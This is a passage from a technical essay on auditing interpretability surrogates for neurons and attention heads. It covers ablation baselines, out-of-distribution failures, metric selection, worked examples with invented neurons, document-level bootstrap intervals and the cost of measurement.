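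Rushing and Nanda traced perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalisation, the step that divides the model's internal representation by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the representation smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains, including the evidence for the correct token. The effect can be strong with zero ablation. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

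Zero ablation is therefore an imperfect baseline, and a second baseline that replaces the head's output with its average over many texts is worth adding. The two also measure different things. If a head adds the same vector to every input, setting its output to zero may do damage, but replacing the output with its average does none, because the head carries no information about the input.

Replacing heads cumulatively adds another complication, because a component that could compensate for the first replaced head may itself be replaced before the fiftieth head is. The drop in performance from each replacement then depends on the order, and the drops from replacing heads one at a time may not add up to the drop from replacing a quarter of the model. Measuring the error in a head's output, or the change in its direct effect, avoids this problem because neither measure includes the response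 of later components.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* instead tests a surrogate by disabling the components it omits. For a rule in which the model's decision depends on attention in layer 9, the test makes attention uniform in all other layers and checks whether the rule still matches the model. A rule that matched only because of components it omits would fail.

### Text unlike the test text

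Both overlap and the performance lost by swapping in the surrogate can change when the text changes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to match 20 types of brackets. They simplified the attention head in the second layer, for example by keeping only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine where it attends. When they kept four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's.

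A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on its top-scoring token, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the simplified model did slightly better. An auditor relying on it would have overestimated the original's ability.

They saw similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the code. After simplification, the model's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java but as little as 61% on the other languages. A readable program written from examples could fail in the same way, although these simplifications are not readable programs. Hayes and colleagues measured soft IoU only on TinyStories,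 so it is unknown how well their programs match attention in legal text or computer code.

Results from ablation can also fail to carry over. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, or had unequal numbers. A model could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Strings such as "())(" show which rule it learned, because they have equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

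Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention distinguished positions with nesting errors from other positions in familiar strings. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Yet removing some of these heads made models follow the rule more strongly, so those heads had been suppressing the behaviour their presence predicted. The effect that removing a head had on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones.

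This is a reason not to discard an attention program just because deleting its head changes nothing. The pattern may still indicate how the model will treat unfamiliar inputs. But Li and colleagues could establish the link only by comparing many models trained on the same task, and an auditor usually has just one. In that case, the auditor can keep the program fixed and repeat both the overlap score and the replacement test on the kind of text the model will process in use.

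## Putting a set of scores together for one surrogate

An auditor with hundreds of surrogates to judge can't run every measurement on each one, and a report with thirty scores per surrogate would be hard to use. Someone has to choose a few scores that cover the likely failures. Medical imaging researchers have a procedure for making this choice, and much of it also applies to neurons and attention heads.

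### How Metrics Reloaded chooses metrics

Researchers often choose metrics out of habit. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports that organizers of a quarter of biomedical image analysis competitions between 2018 and 2022 justified their metrics by saying they were commonly used, while organizers of more than half gave no justification.

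As an alternative, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure that 73 statisticians, physicians, computer scientists and other experts agreed on. They used a Delphi process, in which experts fill in questionnaires individually, receive feedback on the group's answers and then respond again. After five workshops and nine surveys, at most 7% of the experts disagreed with any part of the result.

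The procedure starts with a *problem fingerprint*, a written profile of the task. It records whether the task is to classify whole images, find objects or outline them, what the users care about (such as exact outlines or only the centres of cells), how small and how rare the targets are, and whether some images contain none.

A decision tree then leads from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. For outlining, it normally recommends an overlap score such as Dice or IoU plus a boundary score. If false positives and false negatives aren't equally serious, an F-beta score replaces the overlap score. F-beta is a version of F1 that weights recall more or less than precision. If the targets are only a few pixels across, the tree suggests counting objects instead. The final rules cover practical matters such as averaging and confidence intervals.

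Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend combining metrics from different families, since closely related scores tend to miss the same errors. They also say the choice of metric should depend only on the problem, so training a network on Dice is no reason to evaluate it with Dice. Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated with soft IoU partly because they had already used it to rank the programs.

Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, so their recommendations rest on expert agreement and worked cases. The recommendations cover only references that fall into categories, which excludes graded attention weights. Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise scoring each image separately and then averaging, which works badly for a neuron that is inactive in most documents. It therefore makes sense to adopt the order of their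 steps (profile first, scores second) but not their decision tree.

### Questions to answer before seeing the scores

An auditor can write a similar profile for a surrogate by answering five questions:

1. What does the surrogate claim? "Active in texts about finance" is a claim about whole texts, so the auditor should count texts. A program that returns exact tokens claims more, and the auditor should count tokens. The profile should also state which kinds of text and which range of activations the claim covers.
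2. Which errors cost most? If a miss is worse than a false alarm, recall matters more than precision, and recall on a dangerous trigger may matter more than anything else.
3. How rare is activation, and how rare is the rarest trigger that matters? The answer determines how much text the test needs. For rare activation it also rules out accuracy as a main score.
4. Does position matter? If being one token off is harmless, a score with a tolerance is appropriate. Otherwise it would hide errors.
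5. Will people read the surrogate, or will it replace the component in the model? A replacement requires a replacement test, while overlap scores may be enough for a description.

The auditor should write down the answers before anyone calculates a score, because with a dozen scores to choose from, even a poor surrogate will probably do well on one of them.

### One neuron and four surrogates

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. Its common trigger is the percent sign, with 900 activations, and its rare trigger is the word "password", with 100. Each activation lasts one token, and no two are close together. Four surrogates compete to describe it:

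- *common-only* finds every percent sign and no passwords;
- *patchy* finds 90% of each;
- *late* finds everything, but always marks the next token;
- *broad* finds everything and also marks 1,000 unrelated tokens.

| Surrogate | IoU | Precision | Recall, percent sign | Recall, "password" | IoU with one-token tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common-only | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| patchy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
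| late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| broad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the recall for each trigger distinguishes common-only from patchy. Someone who relied on the other three scores could easily accept common-only and conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with passwords.

For a person who wants to know what the neuron responds to, late is the best of the four, although its IoU is 0. It describes both triggers perfectly except for an offset, which a reader can quickly correct. It would also work well as an alarm if a reviewer sees the whole sentence around each marked token. But software that automatically deleted the marked tokens would always delete the wrong ones.

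If exact tokens matter, the choice depends on the cost of a missed password. Let a false alarm and a missed percent sign each cost 1, and a missed password cost w. The total costs are then

- common-only: 100w
- patchy: 90 + 10w
- broad: 1,000

Patchy has the lowest weighted error when w is between 1 and 91, and broad has the lowest above that. Common-only does so only if a missed password matters less than a missed percent sign. The auditor doesn't need an exact value of w, and can just decide whether missing a password is more or less than 91 times as bad as a false alarm.

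The ranking changes again if the surrogate will replace the neuron in the model. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. Deleting the neuron makes the output wrong on 1,000 tokens. Common-only and patchy are each wrong on 100, broad on 1,000 and late on 2,000. By this count, broad is no better than deletion, and late is twice as bad because it misses every real activation and adds a false one next to each.

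This count can't replace a real test, because the model may use the neuron mainly on one trigger. If the model uses the neuron only for passwords, inserting the common-only surrogate raises the loss as much as deleting the neuron does. Measuring the loss separately for each trigger would show this.

### Why a pass mark doesn't transfer

Published figures don't support a single IoU above which any surrogate is good enough. Bau and colleagues counted an image neuron as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. The mean scores for the attention programs, excluding BERT, are between 0.61 and 0.79, and Hayes and colleagues describe heads below 0.60, fifteen times the cut-off for image neurons, as poorly fitted.

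Much of this difference arises because a trivial surrogate would score much higher in one case than in the other. With binary masks, a surrogate that predicts activity everywhere gets an IoU equal to the prevalence, which Bau and colleagues' activation threshold sets at about 0.005. Their IoU cut-off is roughly eight times that score. For GPT-2's attention heads, a program that always attends to the first token would score an estimated 0.40 to 0.57, so the programs' mean of 0.69 is less than twice the trivial score.

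Testing components that shouldn't have a clear meaning gives a more demanding floor. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserved all the information in the layer. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Most matches therefore depend on the network's own units, but some random mixtures also pass the 0.04 cut-off, so an auditor can't rule out a chance match for a single label that scores near it.

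For the invented neuron, predicting activity everywhere scores only 0.001, but a search for the percent sign scores 0.9, so the search is the more useful baseline. An elaborate formula with an IoU of 0.91 could get nearly all of its score from that single character.

Scores also have a ceiling, which may be well below 1. A component may not follow any rule short enough to read, or the available vocabulary may lack the right concept. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit can't score well if the concept it detects is missing from their data set. For logical formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin's search is guaranteed to find the ceiling for a given length and list of concepts. Nobody can search all possible programs, so the best score found so far is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

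One can estimate the ceiling by training a small, unreadable model on the same inputs as the surrogate, such as the current and previous token. If that model reaches an IoU of only 0.55 on new text, a readable rule based on the same two tokens is unlikely to do much better. But the estimate may be too low if the model is badly trained.

Two invented heads illustrate why the floor and ceiling matter.

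| Head | Trivial baseline | Program | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Any single pass mark between 0.45 and 0.82 would accept the program for head A and reject the one for head B, even though A's program barely improves on the baseline and B's is close to the best available. Being close to the ceiling doesn't make B's program a good substitute for the head, because a low ceiling means that readable rules leave much of the head's behaviour unexplained. An auditor should reject any claim that depends on the unexplained behaviour.

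Pass marks should be based on the intended use. For a password alarm, the auditor might require a recall of at least 0.95 on passwords. The auditor might also require a precision of at least 0.3, because reviewers have time to check about three alarms for each real activation. Both thresholds depend on what the users can tolerate, not on scores from other projects.

### Confidence intervals by document

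A surrogate that barely passes on one set of documents might fail on another. The *bootstrap* estimates how much a score would vary by resampling the test data:

1. Record the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each document.
2. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the original set. The same document can appear more than once.
3. Add up the counts for the drawn documents and calculate the score.
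4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing whole documents matters because tokens in the same document tend to resemble each other. The common-only surrogate has an IoU of 0.9. If every activation is in a different document, the interval is about 0.88 to 0.92. But if all 100 passwords come from two long manuals, with 50 in each, the interval is about 0.78 to 1, because some resamples contain neither manual and others contain five copies. Resampling single tokens would give the narrow interval in both cases.

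André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how reliable such intervals are. They used the results of 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks, and repeated the test for classification. For each model and task, they treated a smoothed version of the results as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value. Reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and how it was averaged.

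In the classification tasks, averages that gave each class equal weight needed more cases than pooled scores. The same probably holds for averages over triggers, since a trigger with few examples has as much influence as one with many. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the resampled range around the original score, usually did worse than the percentile method described above.

The bootstrap fails when the surrogate makes no errors on the test set. Every resample then gives a perfect score, so the interval shrinks to a single point. André and colleagues call such intervals misleading because they leave out the uncertainty about cases missing from the test set. If a surrogate finds all of a trigger's examples, a better figure to report is the lowest plausible true recall, such as 55% for five out of five.

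A formula gives a rough idea of the error before any resampling. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a measured score is likely to be from its true value. For IoU, with 95% probability,

error ≤ √(3.69 / (2 × (TP + FP + FN)))

The common-only surrogate has a union of 1,000 tokens, so its IoU could be off by up to 0.043, even though the corpus has a million tokens. With a union of 10 tokens, the limit is 0.43, which is too large to be useful. The formula assumes the cells are independent, so it underestimates the possible error when activations cluster in a few documents.

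Choosing the best of many labels raises the error limit, from 0.043 to 0.073 with 1,200 candidate labels and a union of 1,000 for each. The label with the highest measured IoU could then have a true IoU up to 0.147 below that of the best label, because the two labels' measurements could be off in opposite directions.

Yan and colleagues also use the bootstrap to check whether the label is stable. They repeat the whole labelling method on 100 resampled data sets, then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until they cover at least 95 runs. If 60 runs produce "percent sign" and 38 produce "number", a report should give both. A stable label can still be wrong, since every run could miss the same rare trigger.

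### How many activations reveal a rare trigger

If a trigger accounts for a share q of a neuron's activations, the chance that n randomly chosen activations include no examples of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows how many activations to sample for a 95% chance of including at least one example, or at least five. A single example looks like noise, while five may be enough for a reader to notice a pattern.

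| Share of activations | At least one example | At least five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 89 |
| 1% | 299 | about 910 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |

The invented neuron is active on one token in 1,000, so collecting 89 activations takes about 89,000 tokens of ordinary text. Finding five examples of a trigger that causes only 0.1% of the neuron's activations would take about nine million tokens. These figures assume the examples are independent. If passwords occur mostly in a few manuals, the number of manuals matters more than the number of tokens.

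A few examples of the trigger are enough to detect a surrogate that misses it completely. Patchy misses one password in ten, so it would miss both of two independent examples only 1% of the time, whereas Common-only always misses both. Finding the examples is harder. Writing them takes much less work than searching for them but works only for triggers that someone already suspects, so the auditor also needs a large sample of ordinary text.

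### What the measurements cost

Once the activations and the surrogate's predictions are saved, most of these scores take almost no compute. Human judgement is more expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people check one label against every image in their data set would cost about $600. Selecting the most informative images reduced the cost about thirtyfold, and a better way of combining the answers reduced it by another factor of five, to about $4. They were estimating a correlation, so the savings for IoU may differ.

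Replacement tests need no raters, but they require running the model again for every surrogate. An auditor who uses IoU to decide which surrogates to test, as Hayes and colleagues did, should also test a few low-scoring ones to check whether the filter rejects useful replacements.

The table lists the main failures, with the cheapest measurement that reveals each.

| Failure | Score that hides it | Measurement that shows it | Cost of that measurement |
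|---|---|---|---|
| misses a rare trigger | IoU by token | recall for each trigger, with the number of examples | finding or writing examples and grouping them |
| is too broad or too narrow | IoU, Dice | precision and recall | none, since the counts are the same |
| makes many false predictions for a rarely active component | accuracy, balanced accuracy, ROC area | precision on a sample of the surrogate's own predictions | about 50 checks |
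| merges or splits events | IoU by token | event scores with a stated matching rule | agreeing on the rule |
| is always one token off | any score with a tolerance | IoU after shifting the predictions | a few seconds of computing |
| fits only the strongest activations | IoU at one high threshold | IoU at several thresholds, with a baseline for each | stored activations and a recount |
| copies only an attention sink | soft IoU | first-token baseline, and the score without the first column | a one-line program and a check of the value vectors |
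| fails on a few documents | a single average | counts for each document | storage |
| won a search by luck | the score used in the search | the same score on new documents | a further test set |
| rests on too few examples | any score without an interval | bootstrap by document | computing time, and more text if the interval is wide |
| matches the component but changes the model's predictions | every overlap score | replacement test, compared with deletion | new runs of the model for each surrogate |
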